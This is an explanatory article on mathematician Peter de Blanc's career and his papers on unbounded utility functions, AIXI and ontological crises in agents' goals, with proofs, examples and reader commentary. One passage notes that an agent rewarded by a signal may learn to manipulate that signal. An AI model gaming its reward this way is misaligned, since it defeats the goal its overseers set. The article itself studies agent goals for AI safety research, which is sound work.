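# Peter de Blanc's career and research on the goals of artificial agents

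## Education and the route to the Singularity Institute

Peter de Blanc is a mathematician who worked with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. De Blanc is best known for three short papers on the goals of artificial agents, posted between 2007 and 2011. In the first, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc proved that if an agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and puts no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, it cannot choose between actions by the average value of their outcomes, because that average does not exist. A 2009 paper extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. The third, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), is about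 an agent whose goal refers to things in its old model of the world, such as atoms, that may be missing from its new one.

The record of how de Blanc came to write his papers is limited mostly to a one-page biography, the affiliations under the papers' titles and some blog posts. Most of it is hard to follow without a few terms from decision theory, so those come first.

### Agents, utility and Friendly AI

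De Blanc defined an agent as "any person or thing that performs actions in order to achieve a goal". A shopper and a chess program are both agents by that definition. The usual mathematical representation of an agent's goals is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. Because the agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, it averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighting each by the probability of its outcome, to get the action's expected utility. A standard decision-theoretic agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

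In the 2007 paper the environment is a kind of black box. The agent feeds in a whole number k, the box returns another whole number, and the agent cares about what comes back. De Blanc wrote the expected utility of the input as

$$EU(h(k)) = \sum_{f \in H} p(f)\,U(f(k))$$

Here h is the box's true rule, H is the set of rules the agent thinks possible, p(f) is the probability it gives to rule f, and U(f(k)) is the utility of the number that rule f would return.

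Suppose the agent has three hypotheses about what the box will return if fed a 5: 0 (probability 1/2), 4 (probability 1/4) or 8 (probability 1/4). If the agent's utility equals the number returned, the expected utility is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Suppose also that feeding in a 6 is certain to return 2. The agent should then choose the 5. But if its utility has a ceiling, so that any number above 3 is worth only 3, the expected utility of the 5 drops to 0 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, and the agent should choose the 6. A utility function with such a ceiling is called bounded, and much of de Blanc's early work depends on whether the agent's utility function is bounded.

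The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, so it has infinitely many hypotheses to add up, and it acts to maximise the reward it expects to receive. Nobody could build it exactly. De Blanc cited AIXI in 2007 as an example of a theory that spreads probability over all computable functions, and again in 2011 as an example of an agent whose goal depends only on its own inputs.

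The people around de Blanc studied such idealised agents because they expected real ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, though the Institute's writers often meant something far more capable. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) summarises their worry fairly, although Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was a critic of the Institute. A sufficiently intelligent AGI would probably have a utility function, would reshape the world to maximise it, and would be too powerful for people to stop. The outcome would then depend on what the function is. The Institute used the term "Friendly AI" for a powerful AI whose goals are good for people and stay so as it improves itself.

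### From Temple University to the Institute

The main source for de Blanc's early years is *Peter de Blanc*, a biography on the advisory-board pages of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. It describes de Blanc as "a young Bayesian from Philadelphia", meaning someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. De Blanc earned a BS in mathematics from Temple University in Philadelphia and received the Copple Award for Excellence in Mathematics in 2006. They had been thinking about existential risk for several years and came across the Singularity Institute's work in 2003.

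How de Blanc came across the Institute is unknown. By then it had published a long document called "Creating Friendly AI", and in 2003 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning. In April of that year, Yudkowsky told SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism and superintelligent AI, that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers". Any of these could have reached a mathematically minded reader in Philadelphia such as de Blanc.

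According to the biography, de Blanc also planned to work with the Institute in the near future on "a theory of goal systems for self-improving optimization processes". The theory would address what kind of goal a machine can have if it keeps rewriting itself, and how that goal can survive the rewriting. This was close to the centre of the Institute's programme. Years later, in an interview with Karnofsky (2011), its staff still described keeping one overall goal constant through changes to the source code as a main research question. At the time of the biography, de Blanc was also working on "a graph perception system", but the biography gives no details about it.

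The page is undated, but it cannot be older than the 2006 award. It describes work with the Institute as still to come, which would be odd after 2009, when de Blanc put the Institute's name on a paper. It also doesn't mention the first paper, posted in December 2007, although that paper is about the kind of goal system the biography says de Blanc will work on. De Blanc would probably have wanted to include a new theorem on the subject. This is weak evidence, since short biographies leave things out and web pages aren't always updated, but 2006 or 2007 seems more likely than 2008 or 2009.

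The affiliations on the papers tell a clearer story.

| Paper | Affiliation under the title |
| --- | --- |
| 2007 | Department of Mathematics, Temple University |
| 2009 | Temple University, "in association with" the Singularity Institute |
| 2011 | The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence |

Over four years, de Blanc moved from a university department to the Institute, claiming both affiliations for a time in between. Two other sources support the last step. Karnofsky's notes from February 2011 list de Blanc as a research fellow, and de Blanc's post *AGI/FAI Theorist for Hire* mentions employment there. The middle step is less clear, because "in association with" could mean anything from regular collaboration to a friendly exchange of drafts.

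A master's degree at Temple would fit this sequence, but none of these documents establishes one. The biography attaches the year 2006 to the award, and that year may not apply to the BS. If it does, de Blanc was still listing the mathematics department as an affiliation more than a year after graduating, as a graduate student or a recent graduate with no other affiliation might. The biography doesn't settle the question, because one written in 2006 or 2007 would list only the BS even if de Blanc had begun a further degree.

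It is equally uncertain whether de Blanc joined one of the Institute's summer programmes. The Institute began taking summer interns in 2008 and set up a Visiting Fellows programme in 2009, and a stay in either would fit the wording on the 2009 paper. Another hint is that de Blanc, in the acknowledgements of the 2011 paper, thanks Roko Mijic for discussing its ideas in 2009. But the two could have discussed ontologies by email, and the surviving record of the 2009 summer group gives a head count without names.

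### The Institute de Blanc joined

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, with the stated mission of creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel became an important donor through a fundraiser that winter, matching other people's gifts up to $100,000. When Karnofsky asked about its finances in early 2011, the staff put total expenses at around $500,000 a year and the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. The Institute recruited largely online, first through SL4 and later through two blogs, Overcoming Bias (from 2006) and LessWrong (from 2009). Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*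 (2009) reports that fifteen LessWrong readers had spent the previous summer in a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards and a list of projects. It offered new applicants room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no other stipend, and welcomed academic credentials without requiring them. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described the organisation's first twelve years as mostly movement-building and said it now intended to focus on research instead. The Institute changed its name on 30 January 2013. De Blanc's papers therefore date from a period when technical research was a small part of the Institute's work and someone with a mathematics degree and a blog was a plausible recruit.

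### Space and Games, and a meteorite

De Blanc had a blog called Space and Games and later also posted on LessWrong. The Lifeboat page quotes one early article, "Games with Graphs", which compares the board game Go with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. De Blanc argues that Life is more like physics because each state determines the next, whereas in Go the next position depends on choices the rules leave to the players. Since Life can carry out any computation, one could build a mind inside it, and everything that mind thought would follow from the starting pattern. But Life, unlike Go, has no goal. De Blanc then asks whether physics has a goal, meaning a morality that exists independently of any beings in the universe. The article contains no theorem, but it already separates a world's rules from anyone's goal in that world, a distinction on which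 the later papers depend.

De Blanc's LessWrong posts are mostly about how a reasoner with limited resources should handle probabilities and preferences. In *Epistemic vs. Instrumental Rationality* (2009), for example, he supposes that the chance of a meteorite hitting his apartment tomorrow is 10⁻¹⁸ and asks whether 0 or 1/2 would be the better approximation.

Nearly everyone's first answer is 0. De Blanc's point is that someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to say 1/2. A standard way to measure how badly an approximate probability q misrepresents the true probability p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no event is

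$$p \log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With p = 10⁻¹⁸ and q = 1/2, the first term is about −6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is negligible, and the second is almost exactly 1, so the approximation loses about one bit. With q = 0, the first term divides by zero and the loss is infinite. Intuitively, a person who has ruled an event out completely cannot learn from it when it happens or work out what else would follow if it did.

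The verdict is reversed for somebody who has to live in the apartment. Believing in a 50% chance of a meteorite strike would mean moving all their belongings out, while believing in a zero chance would mean doing nothing, which is what they would have done anyway.

De Blanc hoped the example would be "simple and uncontroversial", but commenters argued about it. One objected that a person who cares only about accuracy should not use the word "better", because it already implies a preference. Another suggested that the result was an artefact of the chosen measure, which seems right to me as far as the arithmetic goes.

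The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that is always finite, is about 0.31 bits for a probability of 1/2 and practically zero for a probability of 0, so the person in the apartment does better by this measure. The example therefore shows a conflict between usefulness and one particular notion of accuracy, a narrower claim than the post makes.

In the most useful comment, a meteorite shield costs S and a strike does damage M, so the shield is worth buying when pM is greater than S. Someone who has rounded p to 0 never buys it, and someone who has rounded p to 1/2 buys it whenever M is more than twice S. Which mistake is worse depends on M. If the shield costs $100 and the probability is 10⁻¹⁸, rounding to 0 gives the right decision until the damage passes 10²⁰ dollars, far more than any apartment is worth. De Blanc's argument for 0 also relies on the damage being limited, since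 he says even a direct hit would do "only a finite amount of harm". An agent whose possible losses have no upper limit cannot rely on that, because however small a probability it rounds to 0, some loss is large enough to make the rounding a mistake.

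## Why unbounded goals have no usable expected value

Suppose an agent has an endless list of hypotheses about the outcome of an action. It gives hypothesis n the probability 2⁻ⁿ, and if hypothesis n is true, the action is worth 2ⁿ. The probabilities add up to 1, but each hypothesis adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, so the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without bound. Another action might be worth twice as much under every hypothesis. It is clearly better, but its sum also grows without bound, so an agent that compares actions by expected utility can't rank it above the first.

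Making the agent's starting probabilities (its prior) shrink faster fixes the example but not the general problem. If hypothesis n has probability 3 × 4⁻ⁿ, it adds only 3 × 2⁻ⁿ to the expected value, and the total is 3. This works because the payoffs in the example grow at a fixed rate. An agent that considers every computable hypothesis also considers some with payoffs of 5ⁿ, and others with payoffs of 10 to the power 10ⁿ, whose programs are hardly any longer. In the 2007 paper, de Blanc proved that no computable rate of shrinking is fast enough.

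### The 2007 proof

The agent with the black box has already tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. De Blanc assumed that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far. These probabilities must have a computable lower bound, though they need not be computable themselves. This means that some program can take the number of any program in a fixed list and return a figure no higher than the probability of the function that the listed program computes. The absolute value of the utility function must be at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

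Standard priors easily meet the lower-bound condition because they weight a program by its length or its place in the list, which one can determine without running the program.

The proof depends on a function that grows extremely fast:

$$B(n) = \max\{\varphi_m(k) : m \le n\}$$

Here φₘ(k) is the output of program m on input k, and programs that never halt on k don't count. De Blanc compared B to the busy beaver numbers, a sequence that grows too fast for any program to calculate. For every computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n.

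To see why, suppose B exceeded f at only finitely many places. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number, so some program, number r, ignores its input and outputs F(r). B(r) covers program r, so B(r) is at least F(r). This contradicts the fact that F is greater than B everywhere.

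The next step is to build an environment Eₘ from each program m. On inputs the agent has already tried, Eₘ returns the known results, so the evidence can't rule it out. On any other input, it runs m on k, then searches for and returns the first whole number whose utility must be at least as large in size as m's output. This search always succeeds because the computable lower bound on the utility's size is unbounded. So if m halts on k, the agent has to consider Eₘ as a hypothesis, with a payoff of size at least φₘ(k).

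Writing the program for Eₘ doesn't require running program m, so there is also a computable lower bound ℓ(m) on the probability of Eₘ. Let q(n) be the largest value of 1/ℓ(m) among the programs up to number n, rounded up. Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, take the program m, no later than j in the list, whose output is B(j). Then

$$|U(E_m(k))| \ge B(j) \ge q(j) \ge \frac{1}{\ell(m)} \ge \frac{1}{p(E_m)}$$

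Multiplying both ends by p(Eₘ) shows that this hypothesis contributes a term of size at least 1. B(j) rises without limit, so the payoffs do too, and they must come from infinitely many different hypotheses. The series therefore has infinitely many terms of size at least 1, so it can't converge, because that would require its terms to shrink towards 0. For the same reason, negative utilities can't make it converge by cancelling positive ones.

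The theorem covers every unbounded computable utility function, because each is at least as large as itself. A bounded utility function always has an expected utility, because an average can't exceed the bound. So a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. More evidence doesn't change this, since each Eₘ reproduces any finite set of results.

One step needs a repair because q is supposed to include 1/ℓ(m), which doesn't exist when ℓ(m) is 0. The body of the paper requires the lower bound to be positive only for programs that compute a hypothesis the agent must consider. If program m never halts on k, then Eₘ returns nothing for k and is not such a hypothesis, so ℓ(m) may be 0. The abstract requires a positive bound everywhere, which would avoid the problem. Taking the maximum only over programs with ℓ(m) greater than 0 is enough to fix the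 step. A program can check whether a fraction is positive, so q stays computable. The programs that attain B(j) all halt, so they remain in the maximum and the rest of the argument still holds.

A LessWrong commenter noticed a related mistake. De Blanc wrote that every Eₘ belongs to the set of functions that fit the data, but the commenter objected that some Eₘ never return an answer, and wondered whether the agent would have to give those positive probability too. It wouldn't, since the argument relies only on the Eₘ built from programs that halt. The mistaken statement may explain the missing check, because if it were true, ℓ(m) would never be 0.

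### Policies and whole histories

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) describes an agent that interacts with its environment forever. At each step, the agent acts and then receives a perception, which may depend on all its actions so far. The agent compares policies, which are rules for choosing the next action from the history, and its utility function assigns a number to the whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

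No program can read an infinite sequence to the end, so the paper defines "unbounded" in terms of finite beginnings. De Blanc called a utility function computably unbounded from above if some program can calculate, for certain finite beginnings, a minimum utility that holds for every continuation, and if these minimums can be arbitrarily large.

For example, suppose each perception is a 0 or a 1, and the utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever comes. A sequence that begins 1110 then has a utility of 3, whatever follows. If the perceptions came from fair coin flips, the expected utility would be 1, even though the utility has no upper limit. The lack of a limit becomes a problem only when the agent also considers every computable environment, because some of these produce enormous runs of 1s without being correspondingly improbable.

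The proof follows the method of the earlier one. To find a beginning that guarantees a given utility, de Blanc runs the program on all possible beginnings for more and more steps, so that a calculation that never ends cannot block the search. The environment then repeats what the agent has already seen, continues with a sequence of high utility, and ignores the agent's actions. The results hold for every policy, at any time.

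| Utility function | Expected utility of any policy |
| --- | --- |
| Computably unbounded from above | Undefined or plus infinity |
| Computably unbounded from below | Undefined or minus infinity |
| Computably unbounded in both directions | Undefined |

The last row follows from the other two, because "undefined" is the only value they share. In the abstract, de Blanc wrote that an unbounded utility function makes the expected utility undefined, which is too strong when utility is unbounded in only one direction. In the example with the run of 1s, utility is never negative, so its expected value under a broad prior is plus infinity. That is no more useful than an undefined value for choosing a policy, since every policy gets the same value.

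### A proposed counterexample

In 2011 a LessWrong post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to refute the earlier theorem with a prior that shrinks like 4⁻ⁱ. Its hypotheses were the functions

$$f_i(k) = \left(2\left(1 - 2^{-k}\right)\right)^i$$

with probabilities 3 × 4⁻ⁱ, and the utility was simply the number returned. Since fᵢ(k) never exceeds 2ⁱ, the expected utility of any input is at most 3. The utility function is unbounded and the sum converges. (Most of these functions don't return whole numbers, as the theorem requires, but rounding down would fix that.)

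The counterexample fails because the post's author chose the list of hypotheses. In the theorem, the agent has to consider every computable function that fits the data, and no finite set of data rules out everything except the fᵢ. One commenter pointed out that, whatever inputs the agent has tested, there is a computable function that agrees with f₄ on those inputs and does something quite different on all the others. This function fits the evidence, so the agent must give it a positive probability, but it isn't on the list. The author conceded and added a note to the post saying so.

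Another commenter showed that no program could produce the full list. Given such a program, one could construct a function that fits the data and, at the nth untested input, returns one more than the nth function on the list does. This function would be computable, so it would belong on the list, but it would differ from every entry.

A commenter in the same thread makes a better objection, that the theorem is easy to "oversell". The theorem requires a computable lower bound for the probability of each program's function, even when nobody knows whether the program computes a proper function. The conclusion can fail without this bound. Suppose a hypothesis that first appears as program n gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, divided by 1 plus the size of its largest payoff on the inputs up to n. Every computable hypothesis then has a positive probability. For any given input, all but finitely many terms are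 at most a fixed multiple of 2⁻ⁿ, so every expected utility exists. But this prior has no computable lower bound, because finding a payoff means running a program that may never halt.

Giving every computable hypothesis some probability is therefore not enough to make the sum diverge. However, the priors in the theory of AIXI do have the computable lower bound, so the objection narrows the theorem's scope but leaves it relevant to the agents de Blanc had in mind.

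### Changing the prior or the utility function

De Blanc ended the 2009 paper with four ways to avoid the result and called a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest. The agent could also consider fewer environments, have an uncomputable utility function, or care about something other than its perceptions.

An unbounded goal can have a usable expected value if the agent considers fewer environments. If a program can list the remaining hypotheses and calculate their payoffs, a computable prior can assign probabilities that shrink fast enough to offset those payoffs. The agent still has to use such a prior, and it has to assign zero probability to hypotheses that its evidence hasn't excluded. The person who proposed the failed counterexample was willing to do that for the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on 21 October 2011. Most people would ignore that hypothesis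 too. It is harder to decide which other hypotheses to exclude, since one of them might describe the true environment.

An agent can keep all the hypotheses and penalise large payoffs instead. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* applies this idea to a puzzle in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises an astronomically large reward. It proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the size of the promised payoff, which limits how much an agent can lose to such offers. This penalty alone would not make an infinite sum converge. If each probability is 1 divided by the payoff, every term equals 1 and the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so the penalty has to multiply weights that already have a finite sum.

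Unbounded utilities are mathematically acceptable as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough, as a reader noted in a comment on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a 2022 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. But de Blanc's theorem shows that an agent can't make those outcomes unlikely enough if it keeps every computable hypothesis and its probabilities have a computable lower bound.

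De Blanc suggested an uncomputable utility function, the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. It has no upper bound, but very complex sequences need long programs, which have low probabilities. De Blanc stated that every policy has a finite expected utility with this utility function. This is true for the paper's sample prior, where program number i has a weight of 2⁻ⁱ.

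Expected complexity is infinite under a prior that gives an environment of complexity K a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, the usual choice for AIXI. The environments that produce n ones followed by endless zeros are enough to show this. Describing n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, so the terms K × 2⁻ᴷ are at least some fixed multiple of 1/(n log₂ n), and the sum of those diverges.

The 2009 theorem does not cover agents that care about the world rather than their perceptions, but their expected utility can still diverge. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes a total utilitarian, for whom twice as many happy lives are twice as good. One possible universe is a program that reproduces everything the agent has seen and then runs a long happy life m↑↑↑m times, where the arrows denote a number vastly larger than m. Specifying m takes about log₂ m extra bits,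 so the probability falls only like 1/m while the number of happy lives grows far faster, and the expected utility diverges. The argument assumes that some of the program's calculations are only workspace, not part of the real universe, which its author admits is a potentially weird metaphysical claim.

### A different decision rule

An agent could compare two actions using only the expected difference in their utilities, without the expected utility of each. The environments in the 2007 proof give the same reward for every untried input, so they would cancel in such a comparison. But the problem returns with a small change, in which Eₘ gives its reward only for k and returns a fixed number for the rival input. B still outgrows q even with a constant added for the rival's utility, so the differences again include infinitely many terms of size at least 1.

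*Evaluating the Infinite*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), proposes giving divergent sums precise infinite values instead of avoiding them. These values are hyperreal numbers, which can be infinite but can still be added, halved and compared. The St Petersburg gamble, which has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of paying 2ⁿ for each positive whole number n, gets the infinite value log₂ ω, rounded down, where ω is a fixed infinite number. A 50% chance of playing the gamble is worth half as much as playing it for certain, so an agent can again prefer the certain play.

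But the answer depends on the order of addition. Adding the contributions of the St Petersburg gamble one coin flip at a time gives ω, while going through the possible utilities in order gives the much smaller log₂ ω. Computable hypotheses have no single natural order, so an agent would need to justify the one it used. Ord also points out that a sum such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … may be positive or negative, depending on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals. An agent with utilities unbounded in both directions may well face such sums. The method makes many infinite gambles comparable, but it doesn't give de Blanc's agent a general way to choose.

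### Bounded utility and recent work on AIXI

A bounded utility function completely solves the convergence problem but, as Ord argues, it also changes how an agent ranks finite outcomes. Someone with a bounded utility function can't hold that an extra happy life always adds the same value, no matter how many others exist.

Discounting future rewards only partly solves the problem. A commenter on the post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* suggested reading the 2009 paper as an argument for discounting. It works if the reward at each step has an upper limit, because the discounted total then has one too. If the reward at a single step can be arbitrarily large, an enormous reward can arrive straight away, before discounting has much effect.

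The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI in its standard form, which has both a limited set of rewards and a discount. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) relies on this when it describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, since expected rewards can be compared only if they exist.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and perceptions. They require the function to be continuous, so histories with a long enough shared beginning have nearly equal utilities, and they allow only finitely many actions and perceptions at each step. Together, these conditions force the utility function to be bounded. They do not cite de Blanc.

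If the utilities had no upper bound, at least one of the finitely many possible first steps would lead to histories with unbounded utilities, and so would at least one of the steps after it. Following such steps forever gives a single infinite history. Histories arbitrarily close to it have arbitrarily large utilities, so the function can't be continuous there. In the example with the run of 1s, that history is the endless run of 1s.

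The same reasoning applies to de Blanc's own definition of a computable utility function on infinite sequences, which requires upper and lower estimates that converge to the true value. Any such function is continuous. If the number of possible perceptions is finite, the function is therefore bounded, and the 2009 theorem applies only to functions like the run of 1s, which meet the weaker condition of being computably unbounded.

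Wyeth and Hutter also study a pessimistic decision rule. AIXI's hypotheses may stop making predictions at some point, and the rule treats the missing probability as complete ignorance and assumes the worst. The resulting value is finite for bounded utility functions but can still be infinite for unbounded ones, so the rule doesn't remove the need for a bound. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth says that any application to AI safety would come much later, and doubts that a safe and useful utility function will be easy to write down.

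Even when utility is bounded, there may be no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent that doesn't discount the future can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns a reward of 1 − 1/t. The reward is always less than 1, so every policy has an expected utility. But whichever step the agent picks, it would earn more by pressing one step later.

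## Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

The 2009 theorem applies only to agents whose utility depends on what they perceive. De Blanc called this "perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption" in the paper, and compared it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends instead of the people themselves. He had already argued against the assumption in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a LessWrong post online by June 2009, a month before the paper. There he called such a utility function "perception-determined". Pleasure minus pain is one example, but the number of living humans is not, because it can change without the agent noticing.

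### Caring about the world

The post answers an argument that every utility function must be perception-determined. According to this argument, people decide using only what is in their minds, so they can compare outcomes only by the experiences they expect to have. On this view, someone who would die to save others must expect a few last moments so satisfying that they outweigh the rest of a lifetime.

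De Blanc found this psychologically unrealistic, but the main reply is that the argument confuses the mind doing the calculation with the future mind that appears in it. To find a plan's expected utility, a person imagines the futures it might lead to and gives each a number. All of this happens in the person's mind, but the imagined futures contain other people too, so the numbers can depend on how many people are alive or how many of them have ice cream cones. The person can still average the numbers in the same way.

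A commenter illustrated the difference with two pills. One cures your dying friend but convinces you that he died. The other lets him die but convinces you that he is healthy and living on another planet, and you occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Anyone who chooses the first pill cares about more than their own future experiences.

The best objection in the comments is that an agent has access only to its sense data. It has to reconstruct the world from its perceptions before it can apply a utility function to the world, so any world-based utility function it can calculate is really a function of its perceptions.

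There is a precise version of this objection, and it is correct. Let h be the complete record of an agent's actions and perceptions, let w be the state of the world, and define

$$V(h) = E[\,U(w) \mid h\,]$$

If the averages exist, U and V have the same expected value under any policy, so they rank all policies identically. The pills don't refute this, because the record includes the moment of choosing, so the value of V would still reflect the friend's death. However, V depends on the agent's beliefs about how perceptions relate to the world. A programmer would need both U and a world model to write V down, and a mistake in the model would carry over into V.

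Research on ideal agents, including Wyeth and Hutter's work on AIXI, has largely kept to utility functions over histories. Daniel Dewey also used such a function while at the Singularity Institute. In *Learning what to value* (2011), he proposed an agent that considers many possible sets of values and weights them by their likelihood, as LessWrong's *Value Learning* summarises it.

A commenter on de Blanc's post noticed that Dewey's paper used perception-determined utility functions even though de Blanc had advised Dewey, and asked whether de Blanc had changed position. Someone, probably de Blanc, replied that such functions don't describe human values well, and remembered Dewey talking about a "hidden reward tape" that wasn't in the paper. This was presumably a record of rewards that the agent couldn't see, which would have made its utility depend on the world again.

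### When the old terms disappear

By 2011, de Blanc had a practical reason for wanting agents to have goals about the world. People build agents to change things outside the agent. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. But a programmer has to define a goal about the world within a model of it, or ontology, and can assign utilities by hand only in a model they understand. A powerful agent will eventually replace that model with a better one. Goals about perceptions avoid this problem because the possible perceptions stay the same when the model changes.

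De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. This causes an ontological crisis. The agent may now predict the region's behaviour better than before, but it can't determine how desirable any state of the region is, so it can't choose a plan.

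### Matching two models

The paper's method applies to finite state models, which have a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading whose probability depends on the new state.

A transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and an output matrix A describe the whole model. Each column of Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state, and each column of A gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in one state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one.

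To translate the goal, de Blanc used a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is probabilistic, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. Its utility is the average over the old states r that it maps to:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \varphi_{rs}\,U_0(r)$$

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models. If the models differed only in the names of their states, φ should match the states exactly, and if the models were nearly the same, it should match them nearly exactly. He expected the second case to matter in practice, since two models of the same reality should both resemble it and therefore each other.

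Finding φ requires a second map, from old states to new ones, which de Blanc wrote as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Together, the maps should let each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action x in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model with φ, applies the old transition matrix T₀ˣ and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined matrix φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should therefore be close to the new transition matrix T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should likewise be close to T₀ˣ.

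De Blanc measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used for the meteorite example. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, its general form is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero if the distributions are the same and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For two matrices, de Blanc added up the divergences of their columns. The best maps minimise

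$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1}) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

The printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the last two terms. The extra factor on the left of each must be a mistake, because the rows of A stand for sensor readings, not states, so the matrices' dimensions don't generally match. The paper's text also says that A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀, as in the version above.

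### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc searched for the maps with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the result. Ten runs found several local optima. The best had this φ:

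| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new ends match the old ends, and the new middle location is split almost equally between the two old interior locations. The goal becomes a utility of 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as de Blanc thought it should.

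φ splits the new middle between old locations 2 and 3 because sending it entirely to either one would make the divergence infinite. Suppose φ sent it entirely to old location 2. In the old model, a step left from there leads to the left end, which φ⁻¹ translates into the left end of the new corridor. But a step left from the new middle actually leads to new location 2, which the translated prediction would rule out. Sending the middle entirely to old location 3 causes the same problem for a step right.

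Splitting the middle avoids the infinite penalty, but some translated predictions are still poor. A step right from new location 2 always leads to the middle, but the prediction made through the old model gives the middle a probability of only 0.283 and location 4 a probability of 0.715. The penalty for this error is about 1.8 bits.

De Blanc wrote that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old locations, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, but not of the new middle, which returns to itself with a probability of 0.276 and is more likely to end up at either of its neighbours. Some loss is unavoidable when five states are translated into four and back.

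The right end is also an easy goal to translate, because the agent's sensor reports it directly. An agent that valued the reading "right end" would have needed no translation. The third of the four old locations is a harder goal, because it looks the same to the agent as the second. De Blanc didn't work out this case, but the third row of φ gives the new utilities as 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent should stand at location 4, one step from the right end, as before.

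Whether that is correct depends on why the programmer chose the third location. If the programmer wanted the agent to be next to something at the right end, location 4 is correct. If the programmer wanted it to be two steps from the left end, the agent should now stand in the middle, which has only about half the utility. Neither model contains the information needed to decide.

### Limits and objections

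De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said that it covers only a certain class of ontologies and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions, and he left continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. The method cannot handle the temperature example because a finite state model has no atoms or other objects inside its states. A classical and a quantum model also may not be nearly the same in the sense the method needs.

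In practice, de Blanc expected an agent to spread its belief over many ontologies, and a program to translate the goal into all of them before anyone turned the agent on. The agent would then start with a complete utility function, but only for the ontologies its programmers had included. He also suggested assigning utilities to some states of a single model and having the agent generalise to the rest. Another of his suggestions was to study how people reinterpret their own values. Besides Roko Mijic, he thanked Steve Rayhawk, who had extensively criticised earlier versions of the paper.

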